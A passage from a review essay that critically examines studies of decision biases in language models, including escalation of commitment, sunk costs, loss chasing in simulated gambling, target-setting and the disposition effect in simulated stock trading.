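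The scenario uses the same divisions, sums of money and dates as Staw's experiment. A model trained on text about the experiment might recognise it and identify which answer counts as the error. Running the same test with a new industry and new numbers would help rule this out.

### Advising someone else

In the second design, also with 2,000 trials, the model played a consultant who had no part in the first investment. A vice-president had made that investment and now wanted to put the new money into either the same division or the other one.

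| Results since the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Continue | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Continue | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

It is hard to tell what these percentages measure. Barkett and colleagues describe them as how often the model backed the vice-president's plan, but they also add them up and report that the model "supported escalation" in 26 per cent of cases. Backing a plan to continue is escalation, but backing a plan to switch is the opposite.

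If the figures measure support for the plan, the model usually approved of leaving a successful division and rarely approved of leaving a failing one, which contradicts the first experiment. If they measure support for the original division, the model mostly defended a successful division when the vice-president wanted to leave it and turned against it when the vice-president wanted to stay. Neither pattern would be sensible in an adviser. On both readings, the zero means that the model never endorsed putting more money into a failing division in 500 trials.

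### Two agents deciding together

The third design had 500 runs, all with a failing investment, in which two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. Barkett and colleagues added the exchange partly because escalation might need a longer engagement than one answer allows. Agents who were peers and decided jointly escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2 per cent). When one agent decided alone as vice-president and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2 per cent.

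If this is right, it matters for anyone who uses several agents to check each other's decisions. It is plausible because each agent's messages stay in the transcript, so by the third round both agents are reading several arguments for the option they first leaned towards, including some of their own.

However, the reported numbers are inconsistent. The average share of money going to the consumer division is 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, but 0.487 overall. Two groups of about 250 runs with those averages would have an overall average of 0.728. The first two figures are also identical to the escalation rates, so they may be in the wrong column.

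A second discrepancy concerns the main result. Barkett and colleagues say that about 68 runs in each condition would be expected to escalate if hierarchy made no difference. The rates they report imply about 182, and 68 is the expected number of runs that would not escalate. This may be a slip in the text. But if the labels in the data are swapped, peers escalated in 0.8 per cent of runs and hierarchies in 53.8 per cent, which reverses the finding. The paper's discussion even groups this experiment with the first two as an example of rational decisions. The paper also gives no cut-off for how much money counts as escalation. The data are public, so a recount could settle the question. Until then, the 99.2 per cent rate reported for peers is weak evidence that peer discussion makes models escalate.

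### A character with a stake in the failing division

The fourth design produced the result most likely to worry a company. The model played a finance executive who had supported Division A for two decades, though the division had declined while a rival grew. Across 2,000 runs, it gave Division A an average of 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget, and in 97.45 per cent of the runs it gave the division at least 60 per cent.

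The character also held stock options whose value depended on Division A. Suppose the options pay $1 million if the division recovers and nothing otherwise, and that increasing its budget from $25 million to $35 million raises the chance of recovery from 20 to 30 per cent. The larger budget then raises the character's expected payoff by $100,000, even if the company would earn more by spending the money elsewhere. Someone who had received the options that morning, and had never worked with the division, would have the same reason to favour the larger budget.

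So continuing may serve the character's interests, much as staying in the Concorde project may have suited the officials involved. The company could still object to the model spending company money to benefit an invented employee, but that conflict of interest doesn't require any effect of past spending.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running four versions of the scenario, with and without the options and with and without the two decades of support. If the share falls sharply when only the options are removed, the model was mostly following the character's incentives. Barkett and colleagues instead compared the average with an even split, which isn't a neutral baseline because the same model gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money in the first experiment. The prompt also told the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs and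 thinking of its legacy, which may have suggested what kind of answer the experimenters wanted.

The spread of the answers is also odd. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61 per cent, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60 per cent, so at least a quarter of the runs gave exactly 64.61 per cent and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60 per cent. If nearly all the runs gave one of these two figures, the average would be about 69 per cent, as it was.

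The two figures equal about $32.3 million and $41.8 million, which are strange sums for a model to choose repeatedly. They might come from numbers in the scenario or from the software that read the answers. Either way, the paper's narrow margin of error, less than half a percentage point on each side, makes the result look more reliable than it is.

### Escalation and sunk costs in larger sets of tests

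Other researchers include past decisions in batteries that test for many biases at once. Malberg and colleagues covered 30 biases with 1,000 tests each, set in management scenarios such as a clinical manager deciding whether to proceed with a drug trial. In their escalation test, the model reads about a past decision and evidence that it should have gone the other way, then chooses how strongly it intends to change the decision, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The past decision is the model's own in one version and someone else's in the other.

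The test therefore varies who made the decision but not the amount spent, so it measures the effect of responsibility, as Staw did, and can't show a sunk-cost effect. People may remember good reasons for their own decisions that the new evidence leaves out, but the model has no such reasons to draw on because it is told only that the decision was its own.

The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, averaged 0.12 in the direction typical of people. A model would get the same score if it rated its intention to change at 70 per cent for someone else's decision and about 62 per cent for its own. But answers of 0 and 10 per cent score 1, the same as answers of 0 and 100, so a few tests with low answers could also produce this average. On average across the twenty models, escalation ranked twenty-first of the 30 biases.

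Another test in the battery is closer to a sunk cost. Malberg and colleagues adapt a 1981 question by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people were less willing to replace a lost theatre ticket than to buy one after losing the same amount in cash. In one version of their test, the model has lost an investment for good and decides whether to make it again. In the other, it has lost the same sum on something unrelated and decides whether to make the investment.

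The money lost and the choice ahead are the same in both versions, but GPT-4o scored 0.74. Answers of 7 and 2 on the test's seven-point scale would score 0.71, so the two versions often produced nearly opposite answers. This is better evidence of history dependence than the escalation score. Some of the gap could still come from what the model infers from the loss, because a business investment that has just failed may look riskier than it did before, while losing a ticket gives no information about the play.

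Later work mistakes the escalation test for a test of the sunk-cost effect. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list sunk cost among the biases in this battery, and write that Malberg and colleagues found models recommending that failing projects continue when sunk costs come up. None of the battery's 30 biases is the sunk-cost effect, so a reader relying on this description would wrongly believe that the effect had been tested on twenty models.

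Huang and colleagues ran a sample from the battery on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, with 100 pairs for each bias. Adding the detail meant to trigger a bias moved the answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points respectively. These averages pool 30 biases, from stereotyping to loss aversion, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so they are almost no evidence about the effect of past investments. Telling the models to think carefully and consider only facts and expected outcomes lowered their accuracy on these tests by 4.4 per cent, where accuracy meant giving the same answer with and without the trigger.

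*Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2024) had earlier tested sunk costs directly. It gave GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 prompts for nine biases and repeated each experiment 150 times. Gemma 2 did best on the sunk-cost question. But the prompt told every model to answer as a human taking part in a social experiment, so a model that continued because of past spending may have been playing that role well.

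### Described gains and losses

Questions about risk can avoid the problem of inference, because the experimenter can state the odds. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its design with two questions from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, a person has just received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000.

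In both questions, the final sums are $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Only the size of the earlier gift and the description of the options differ. Most people take the certain sum in the first question and gamble in the second, which is inconsistent with expected utility if only the final sums matter. The reference point has the same effect in the example of the $30 bet after a morning's loss.

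Bini and colleagues put questions from this literature to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities from evidence, larger and newer models answered less like humans and more accurately. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

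The larger and newer models made fewer errors of calculation, but their preferences were more like people's. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers modestly more rational. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the pattern may not hold for current ones. The results do suggest that a model that is good with probabilities may still be influenced by how a past gain or loss is described.

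### A described past and one the model has acted through

In most of these studies, the prefilled history is only a sentence or two about an investment. It leaves out the small results that followed and the earlier points at which the model could have stopped. The first experiment by Barkett and colleagues is a partial exception because the responsible model chose a division, but it made only that one choice before the experimenter supplied five years of results.

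A model that drops a failing project in a vignette might still persist with one it has worked on for fifty steps. The opposite is also possible, because a dramatic sentence about $10 million and a career at stake may affect a model more than a long record of routine spending would.

Vignettes are most informative about systems that receive their past as a description. When software starts an agent in a new transcript with a note such as "three weeks already spent on this approach", the agent is in the same position as a model reading a scenario. Varying the note while keeping the project the same would directly test whether the described investment affects the agent's choices.

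For an agent that keeps its full transcript, the experimenter could replay a recorded series of the model's own investments and ask for the next decision. A second version would replace the record with a single accurate sentence, and a third would attribute the same investments to someone else. If the model continues equally often in all three, a one-sentence description is a fair substitute for the full record, at least for that task.

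## Repeated gambles with accumulating wins and losses

In a gambling game with many rounds, the transcript records the model's own bets and their results. If the odds are fixed and the model knows them, an earlier loss gives no information about the result of the next bet, unlike the five bad years in Staw's scenario. But each loss does leave the player with less money.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. They took their measures from clinical research on pathological gambling, but they use "addiction-like" only to describe betting patterns and don't claim that models feel cravings.

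Each game started with $100. The machine had a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the bet and otherwise paid nothing, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. In every round the model could bet or stop, and the game ended when it stopped or ran out of money. Stopping before the first bet would have left the model with the most money on average.

The design had 64 conditions, combining two ways of betting with 32 prompts. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose a bet from $5 to $100 in the other half. The 32 prompts were all the combinations of five optional additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint that a hidden pattern might exist, the size of the payout and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in each condition. The prompt for every round listed the earlier bets, results and balances.

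| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Average loss with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $59.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $16.99 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets than when bets were fixed, partly because a player who chooses the bet can lose everything in one round. A player with $100 who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, and with fixed bets the models played between two and nine rounds on average. In 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies, a single large first bet ended the game, so no earlier win or loss could have caused that bet.

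All six are small or low-cost models from 2024 and 2025, and the two with public weights have 8 and 9 billion parameters. The six also differ widely from one another, so the results are weak evidence of how a bigger or newer model would bet.

### How the loss-chasing score works

To measure loss chasing, Lee and colleagues divided each bet by the balance at the time. If r_t is this ratio in round t, the score is the average, over all rounds that ended in a loss and had a bet after them, of

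max(0, (r_{t+1} − r_t) / r_t).

The formula gives the percentage by which the ratio rose after the loss, and counts any fall as zero.

Suppose a model with $100 bets $10 and loses. The ratio of its bet to its balance was 10/100, or 0.100. If it bets $10 again, the ratio is 10/90, or 0.111, which is 11 per cent higher although the bet is the same. After a single loss, the ratio rose by 10 per cent in the games with fixed bets, where the model could not raise its bet, and by 58 per cent in the games where it chose its bets.

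The 58 per cent also includes some of this automatic rise, probably more of it because the chosen bets were larger. Repeating a lost bet that was a share r of the balance raises the ratio of bet to balance by r/(1 − r). The rise is 25 per cent for a $20 bet from a $100 balance and 59 per cent for a $37 bet. The models' average chosen bets ranged from $11 to $45.

Counting falls in the ratio as zero also raises the score. One published prompt includes a history in which a model with $120 bets $15, $20, $15 and $15 and loses every time. The ratio of bet to balance goes from 0.125 to 0.190, 0.176 and then 0.214. The score records rises of 52 and 21 per cent and counts the fall as zero, which gives an average of about 25 per cent even though the last bet is the same size as the first.

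After a single win, the ratio rose by 28 per cent when the model chose its bets. None of this rise was automatic, because the same bet is a smaller share of the larger balance after a win. If a model bets $10 out of $100 and wins, its balance becomes $120, and it must then bet more than $12 to raise the ratio. So the models sometimes increased their bets after winning, as the house-money effect would predict, or at least varied them a good deal. The gap between 58 and 28 per cent can't show that losses had a stronger effect than wins.

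Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can rise mechanically, and say they interpret the score as exposure to risk after a loss. Their supporting analysis of runs of up to five wins or losses uses the same ratio, so it has the same problem. Measuring the change in dollars would avoid this.

When they could choose their bets, five of the six models used phrases such as "recover" and "win back" more often in their written reasoning after losses, with increases of 5 to 18 percentage points. But searching for these phrases also picks up reasoning against chasing losses. In one of the quoted examples, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to recover its losses faster, then warns that raising bets quickly could use up its money.

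### One freedom at a time

A model that chooses its bets, unlike one with a fixed $10 bet, can pick its own stake, change it after a loss and bet larger amounts. To find out which of these mattered, Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B one more freedom at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sets every bet at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
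| Model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet of up to $100 each round | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The model went bankrupt much more often when it could change its bet between rounds, and raising the limit to $100 made no clear difference. It went bankrupt most often under the rules that led to the smallest average bets. Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing a new stake after a loss raises bankruptcy, and that loss chasing happens when the model makes this choice.

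The first half of that conclusion is well supported for this model. Loss chasing is harder to establish, because the rules change which bets are available as well as how much freedom the model has. Under the $70 rule, a model that has lost once has $30 left and must either stake all of it in the next round or stop. It usually stops. If it can pick a new bet, it can also risk $5. A model that turns down a $30 bet but accepts a $5 one may simply prefer small bets.

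Bankruptcy also mainly shows that a player didn't stop. The machine keeps 10 cents of every dollar on average, so a player who bet the same amount every round and never stopped would eventually lose everything. In the 97 games where Llama could vary its bet up to $70 and lost at least once, it always bet again after the first loss. Showing that the loss mattered would require comparing this rate with the rate after a first win, which the experiment's results table leaves out.

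Another control used the same maximum bet for fixed and chosen bets. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played with all five additions in the prompt. In one set of games the software bet the maximum every round, and in the other the model chose any amount up to that maximum. Each cell below gives the bankruptcy rate over 50 games with fixed bets, then over 50 games with chosen bets.

| Model | $10 maximum | $30 maximum | $50 maximum | $70 maximum |
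|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 2% | 0% → 20% | 4% → 26% | 0% → 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% → 12% | 2% → 40% | 30% → 56% | 2% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% → 16% | 12% → 66% | 66% → 84% | 20% → 62% |

At every maximum bet, the models went bankrupt more often when they could choose how much to bet than when the amount was fixed, although their average bets were smaller. For GPT-4o-mini, much of the difference arose because the option to bet small amounts led it to play a losing game more often and for longer. When the only bet on offer was $70, it bet in 36 per cent of games and never bet again after a first loss. When it could choose the amount, it bet in every game, averaged about $21 a bet and always continued after the first loss.

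Gemini placed bets in all 50 games under both rules at the $70 maximum, so differences in participation can't explain its result. It played an average of 2.9 rounds and staked $188 per game with fixed bets, compared with 5.9 rounds and $282 when it chose its bets. Among games with a loss, it continued after the first one in 57 per cent of those with fixed bets and 98 per cent of those with chosen bets.

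When the prompt had none of the five additions, neither GPT model ever went bankrupt, at any maximum or under either rule. The freedom to choose a bet did harm only when the prompt included some encouragement, such as the instruction to set a target or the hint about a hidden pattern.

Not knowing the odds explains some of the losses, but the models also went bankrupt when the prompt gave both the payout and the chance of winning. Llama did so in 79 per cent of those games where it chose its own bets. Those prompts also tended to contain more of the other additions, and bankruptcy rose with the number of additions. In the four models that Lee and colleagues analysed, it rose from 11.5 per cent with no additions to 59 per cent with all five. Among prompts with the same number of additions, bankruptcy was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt gave the odds.

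A more direct instruction, with the information that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the best expected result, had a larger effect. When the models chose their own bets, with a $70 maximum, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini, from 15 to 0 per cent for Gemma, and from 82 to 47 per cent for Llama.

### A smaller balance or a different past

A player can raise its bets after losing without responding to the loss itself. Suppose a win adds twice the bet, and a model always bets just enough to reach $120 with one win. With $100 it bets $10. If it loses, it has $90 and bets $15. If it loses again, it has $75 and bets $22.50. Its ratio of bet to balance rises from 10 to 17 to 30 per cent, which gives it a high loss-chasing score.

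This rule depends only on the balance and the target. The model would bet the same $15 if it had started the game with $90, so the rule satisfies separability. The rule loses money on average, like any betting in this game, but a model that cares a great deal about reaching $120 could follow it consistently.

To separate such a rule from loss chasing, an experimenter has to compare bets at the same balance after different histories. Two short histories would do:

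- The model bets $10 and wins, then bets $30 and loses.
- The model bets $20 and loses, then bets $5 and wins.

Both histories leave the model with $90 after two rounds, one win and one loss. They give the same evidence about the machine, but one ends in a loss and the other in a win. If the model bets more after the history that ends in a loss, the balance can't be the reason. None of the behavioural comparisons above holds the balance fixed in this way, so they don't isolate the effect of earlier outcomes. In a separate analysis of the two open-weight models' internal activity, Lee and colleagues did remove the effects of the balance and the round number.

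By contrast, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes a player's balance without supplying a history of wins or losses. Six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played no-limit Texas hold'em at tables of six. The study measured how often each model voluntarily put in chips before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. Each player normally had 1,000 chips, but in some games one player had only 500 or 100.

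Most models played more cautiously with fewer chips. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro cut back most, entering far fewer hands with 100 chips than with 1,000. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Each decision used only the current state of the game, so earlier hands could affect a choice only by changing how many chips the players had. Rong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of wealth but not any separate effect of earlier outcomes.

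This result is some evidence that having less money doesn't by itself make recent models reckless. But a player with 100 chips can win only about 100 from each opponent, so caution may be good strategy. Each short-stack condition also had only ten runs of 100 hands. The same models might behave differently if the transcript also listed the hands in which they had lost the other 900 chips.

### Targets that models raise during play

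Lee and colleagues studied targets in a second game. In each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles of increasing risk, all of which lost money on average. For the open-weight models, the safest gamble had a 50 per cent chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, the riskiest had a 10 per cent chance of paying 9 times the stake, and each had an expected loss of 10 per cent of the stake.

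Asking the six models to set their own targets nearly doubled the overall bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to about 36 per cent. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference. The effect of setting a target varied widely between models, with GPT-4.1-mini's bankruptcy rate rising from 5.9 to 33.2 per cent and Gemma's barely changing, from 10.6 to 10.9. With a target, models also chose the riskiest gamble more often, which increased their chance of ruin without improving their average return.

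A target may work like a reference point in prospect theory. A model with $100 can leave without a loss if it has no target, but falls short if it has set itself a target of $150. Claude 3.5 Haiku, down to $66 in one game, reasoned that it wanted at least $100 and so needed to gain at least $34.

Models instructed to set a target often raised it. When phrases such as "reach $150" counted as targets, models raised a target in nearly half of the games with the instruction and in 11 to 17 per cent of those without it. When Lee and colleagues counted only targets that the model had stated outright, the rates were 25 to 37 per cent with the instruction and almost zero without it. The 25 to 37 per cent is the more informative figure, because a model with no target can't raise one.

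Raising a target can violate dynamic consistency. If a model plans to stop at $150, reaches $150 and then sets a target of $200, it has departed from its own plan, although no change in the odds justifies this. Lee and colleagues also made a separate count of only the increases that came after the balance had reached the existing target, which is closer to a test of planning than anything else in the study. By this count, all four models that they accessed through companies' APIs still raised their targets more often with the instruction than without it.

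Telling a model to set a target isn't a complete test, because the target doesn't commit the model to anything. In the slot-machine game, a sample prompt from the sixth round still includes the instruction to set a target first, although the model has only $55 left. If a model gets the same request every round, some new targets may just be fresh answers to it, not decisions to abandon the old target. An experimenter could ask for a target once, tell the model that software will end the game when it reaches that target, and compare the target with what the model does when it is free to continue.

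The GPT bankruptcy rates in this game are doubtful. Many replies from the two GPT models reached the length limit before giving a final decision, and the software then took the last option mentioned as the decision. Without the target instruction, the GPT models chose the riskiest gamble in about 5 per cent of the decisions that they stated properly, but in 45 and 36 per cent of all recorded decisions. Misread choices also affect how the rest of a game unfolds. Claude and Gemini gave complete replies, and their combined bankruptcy rate rose from 34 per cent with the plain prompt to 53 per cent with the target instruction.

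Letting the models choose their bets had a large effect in the slot machine game, but here it mostly made the game longer. The maximum bet mattered more. With fixed bets, the bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from 5.8 per cent at a $10 maximum to 46.5 per cent at $70.

### Personas, GPT versions and induced emotion

Other 2026 experiments also give models repeated choices with feedback, but vary something other than the outcomes. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) assigned GPT-4.1 one of three personas and let it play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds. The rich persona had $10,000 and was told to preserve its wealth. The middle-income persona had $500 and aimed for steady growth. The poor persona had $50 and was told to take calculated risks to improve its situation.

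The poor persona's sessions lasted 37.4 rounds on average and the rich persona's 1.1, counting the decision to stop as a round. Over 150 sessions, the rich persona placed only 16 bets. Dubedy interprets this as the model following prospect theory without being told to, since the poor persona would see itself as already at a loss. However, the personas differ in identity, balance and goal all at once, and telling one to take risks and the other to avoid them could be enough to produce the difference.

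In the same study, the middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and about $25 after a run of losses, which Dubedy attributes to a belief in winning streaks. The player's changing balance could explain the gap just as well. The machines paid twice the bet, so a player who started with $500 and bet $25 a round would have $550 after two wins and $450 after two losses. Betting a fixed 5.5 per cent of the balance would then mean about $30 after the wins and $25 after the losses.

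The prompt also didn't give the odds, so a run of wins was some evidence of a good machine. On one of the three machines, the chance of winning started at 40 per cent and rose by 5 percentage points with each loss, so a bet was favourable after three losses. Continuing after losses was a good policy on that machine for any player who had worked this out. The study therefore doesn't isolate dependence on earlier outcomes.

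*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 747 people. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely results. The model saw the result of every choice and regularly rated its happiness from 0 to 100.

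From GPT-4 onwards, each newer model gambled more often, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did. Loss aversion, the extra weight on losses in prospect theory, fell over the same versions until GPT-4.1 gave losses no more weight than gains, and perhaps less. These estimates come from an equation that includes only the options in the current choice. Earlier results appear only in the equation for happiness, where an outcome from k rounds ago has a weight of γ^k. A result from three rounds ago counts for an eighth as much as the latest one if γ is 0.5, and nearly three-quarters as much if γ is 0.9. The estimate of γ was higher for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than for the older models.

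The newer models' reported happiness depended on results from further back, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether those results changed the next choice. Their data might allow such a test. The choices came in random order with known odds, so the same gamble would follow a win in some sessions and a loss in others. Adding the previous result and the running total to the choice equation would show whether either affected the choice.

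In people, earlier wins and losses may affect choices through mood. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tried to create a mood in a model directly. The model first wrote a short scene that would provoke an emotion such as anger, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the transcript while the model played the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists use to study learning from rewards and penalties. The player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of penalties, and the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall.

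On average, the emotions had no significant effect on how well the models played. The researchers then looked more closely at anger. With GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, angry agents that had drawn mostly from the bad decks in the first 20 rounds were slower to switch to the good ones. Anger also made one version of a Qwen2.5-7B agent settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but it had the reverse effect on a GPT-oss-20b agent of the same design. The study covered four models, three agent designs and several measures, with only 18 runs per combination, so a few significant results in opposite directions are weak evidence of a real effect.

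This experiment isolates the effect of one kind of prior event, an angry scene unrelated to the decks, because Ho and colleagues gave the emotional and neutral versions the same underlying sequence of rewards and penalties. But the scene isn't a win or loss in the game. Wins and losses do affect later choices, and they should, because a player learns which decks are bad by losing money on them.

### Risk attitudes without a history

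To detect whether a loss changes how much risk a model takes, an experimenter needs to know how much it takes when it hasn't just lost. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured this for six models and 100 people in three simulated tasks: flying a drone near obstacles, judging the urgency of medical cases and investing money. In each task, the model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to bold. The ratings help show whether a model acted boldly because it saw little danger or because it accepted the danger it saw.

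Most models were consistent when the researchers repeated the same situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always chose the same action for a given risk rating. Grok 4 was the least consistent overall, and chose its most common action only 66 per cent of the time in the medical task. Five of the models also kept the same order from most to least cautious across the tasks, but Grok 4 was the least cautious model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the rankings, but this excludes Grok 4, and five models are a small basis for general claims about stable risk attitudes.

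The researchers reset the model's memory between trials, so the model never saw the results of earlier ones. The study therefore can't show whether the same attitudes would persist after a run of losses.

Asking the model for the same kind of risk estimate in the slot-machine experiment would help explain why it bets more after four losses than at the same balance without them. The model may think a win is due, which is a mistake about probability, or it may have become more willing to take risks.

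## Paper and realized gains and losses in simulated trading

A loss at a slot machine also shrinks the player's balance, so it is hard to tell whether the loss or the smaller balance changed the next bet. The price an investor paid for a share doesn't have this problem. A share trading at $100 will pay the same from now on whether the holder bought it at $80 or $120. The purchase price determines only whether the holder has a gain or a loss, which stays on paper until they sell and is realized when they do.

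In 1985, Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman described the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell assets that have risen and keep assets that have fallen. They attributed it to people's reluctance to make a loss final.

### Which share to sell

Suppose an agent owns a share of X, bought for $80, and a share of Y, bought for $120. Both now trade at $100, and the agent knows that each has an even chance of being worth $115 or $95 next month. It needs $100 today, so it must sell one. Either sale leaves it with $100 and a share with the same prospects, so both sales have the same expected utility.

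Prospect theory does give a reason. If the agent judges each share against its purchase price, then by the rough formula used earlier (√x for a gain of x, −2√x for a loss), selling X is worth 4.47 and keeping Y is worth −7.24, a total of −2.76. Selling Y is worth −8.94 and keeping X is worth 4.89, a total of −4.05. The agent therefore sells X, the winner, and keeps Y for the chance that its price rises toward $120.

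A single sale of X isn't evidence of bias, because the agent had to sell something. To test for bias, the experimenter has to swap the purchase prices and repeat the choice many times. If the agent sells X in 80 per cent of runs when X is the winner and in 60 per cent when X is the loser, it has some general preference for selling X, and X being the winner raises the rate by 20 percentage points.

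The example also removes some good reasons for selling a winner. An investor might expect a share that has risen to fall back, but this agent knows the odds. An investor might want to trim a holding that has grown too large, but both holdings are worth $100. Tax is usually a reason to sell Y instead, because many countries tax realized gains and let investors deduct realized losses. Tax therefore can't explain a disposition effect, but it could hide one if a model applies tax advice to a question that doesn't mention tax.

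Malberg and colleagues included a disposition-effect test with this kind of swap in their set of bias tests. The model owns two assets, one that has recently risen by 10 to 50 per cent and one that has fallen, and chooses which to sell. The swap cancels any preference for one asset's name. But the question gives no odds for future prices, so a model that expects recent price changes to reverse would give the same answers as a model with the bias.

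Researchers can't swap the purchase prices in real accounts, so they measure the disposition effect from sales. The usual measure, which *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect?* (2026) takes from Terrance Odean's work, is the proportion of available gains that an investor realizes minus the proportion of available losses. If, on days when an investor sells something, they sell 20 of the 100 holdings that are ahead and 10 of the 100 that are behind, the disposition effect is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. Raw counts would be misleading in a rising market, where most holdings are ahead and most sales would be of winners even without a bias.

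### A market of model traders

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for the effect in a simulated market with one stock. Each market had 20 copies of one model, or 24 agents split evenly between two models, and the study used fourteen models. Every agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5 per cent interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout, and the prompt included this calculation.

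In each period, an agent received recent prices, its own trades and holdings, and notes it had written the period before. It then forecast the price up to ten periods ahead and placed orders. Ouyang and Sui counted an agent as a seller if it offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy, and as having a gain if the last price was above the average price it had paid. They estimated how much a gain raised an agent's chance of being a seller.

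| What the regression controls for | Extra chance of selling after a gain | The same, also controlling for the agent's price forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between agents | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Differences between agents, rounds and runs of the market | 3.9 points | 3.3 points |

The forecasts matter because an agent that expects the price to fall should sell, whatever it paid. Controlling for them removed about two-thirds of the effect in the simpler comparison, but only about 15 per cent in the fuller one. The regressions with forecasts use about 4,500 fewer observations, out of 65,303, which may account for some of the reduction. The effect remained statistically significant in both comparisons, though barely in the simpler one.

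A belief in price reversals is an unlikely explanation, because the agents tended to expect price trends to continue. When the price had risen by 10 per cent in the last period, they forecast a return about 4 to 6 percentage points higher over the next ten periods, which is a reason to keep a winner.

Overpricing is a more serious problem for the result. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the four starting shares at 14, which is also what a share is worth, so an agent that never buys more has a gain exactly when the share is overpriced. Suppose the price is 18 and the agent expects it to stay there for ten periods. Selling brings in 18 in cash, which earns 0.9 a period, while keeping the share earns 0.7 a period on average and returns only 14 at the end. Selling is sensible for an agent that would otherwise hold the share to the end, and the agent's forecast of an unchanged price doesn't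 reflect this reason to sell.

The controls for rounds and runs don't rule out overpricing as the reason for selling, because they don't remove the effect of the price in a particular round of a particular run. Comparing agents in the same market and round would help, because they see the same price but may have paid different amounts. If agents who paid 12 sell at 14 more often than agents who paid 16, and both groups hold similar amounts of cash and shares, overpricing can't explain the difference.

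Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists in every model they tested, but their table of estimates for it pools all fourteen models instead of reporting each one separately. In the market of DeepSeek V3 agents, prices hardly moved from 14, so the agents seldom had a gain or loss to react to. Ouyang and Sui also tried prompts that encouraged or discouraged the disposition effect in every agent. Neither had a statistically significant effect on the market, while prompts about chasing price trends did.

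They also looked for the effect in the agents' notes, using a DeepSeek model as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored disposition-effect reasoning in the agents' insights 0.06 higher when the price was above 14. Its instructions assigned 0.5 for wanting to lock in profits, which is a good idea when the share is overpriced.

### How far model traders resemble people

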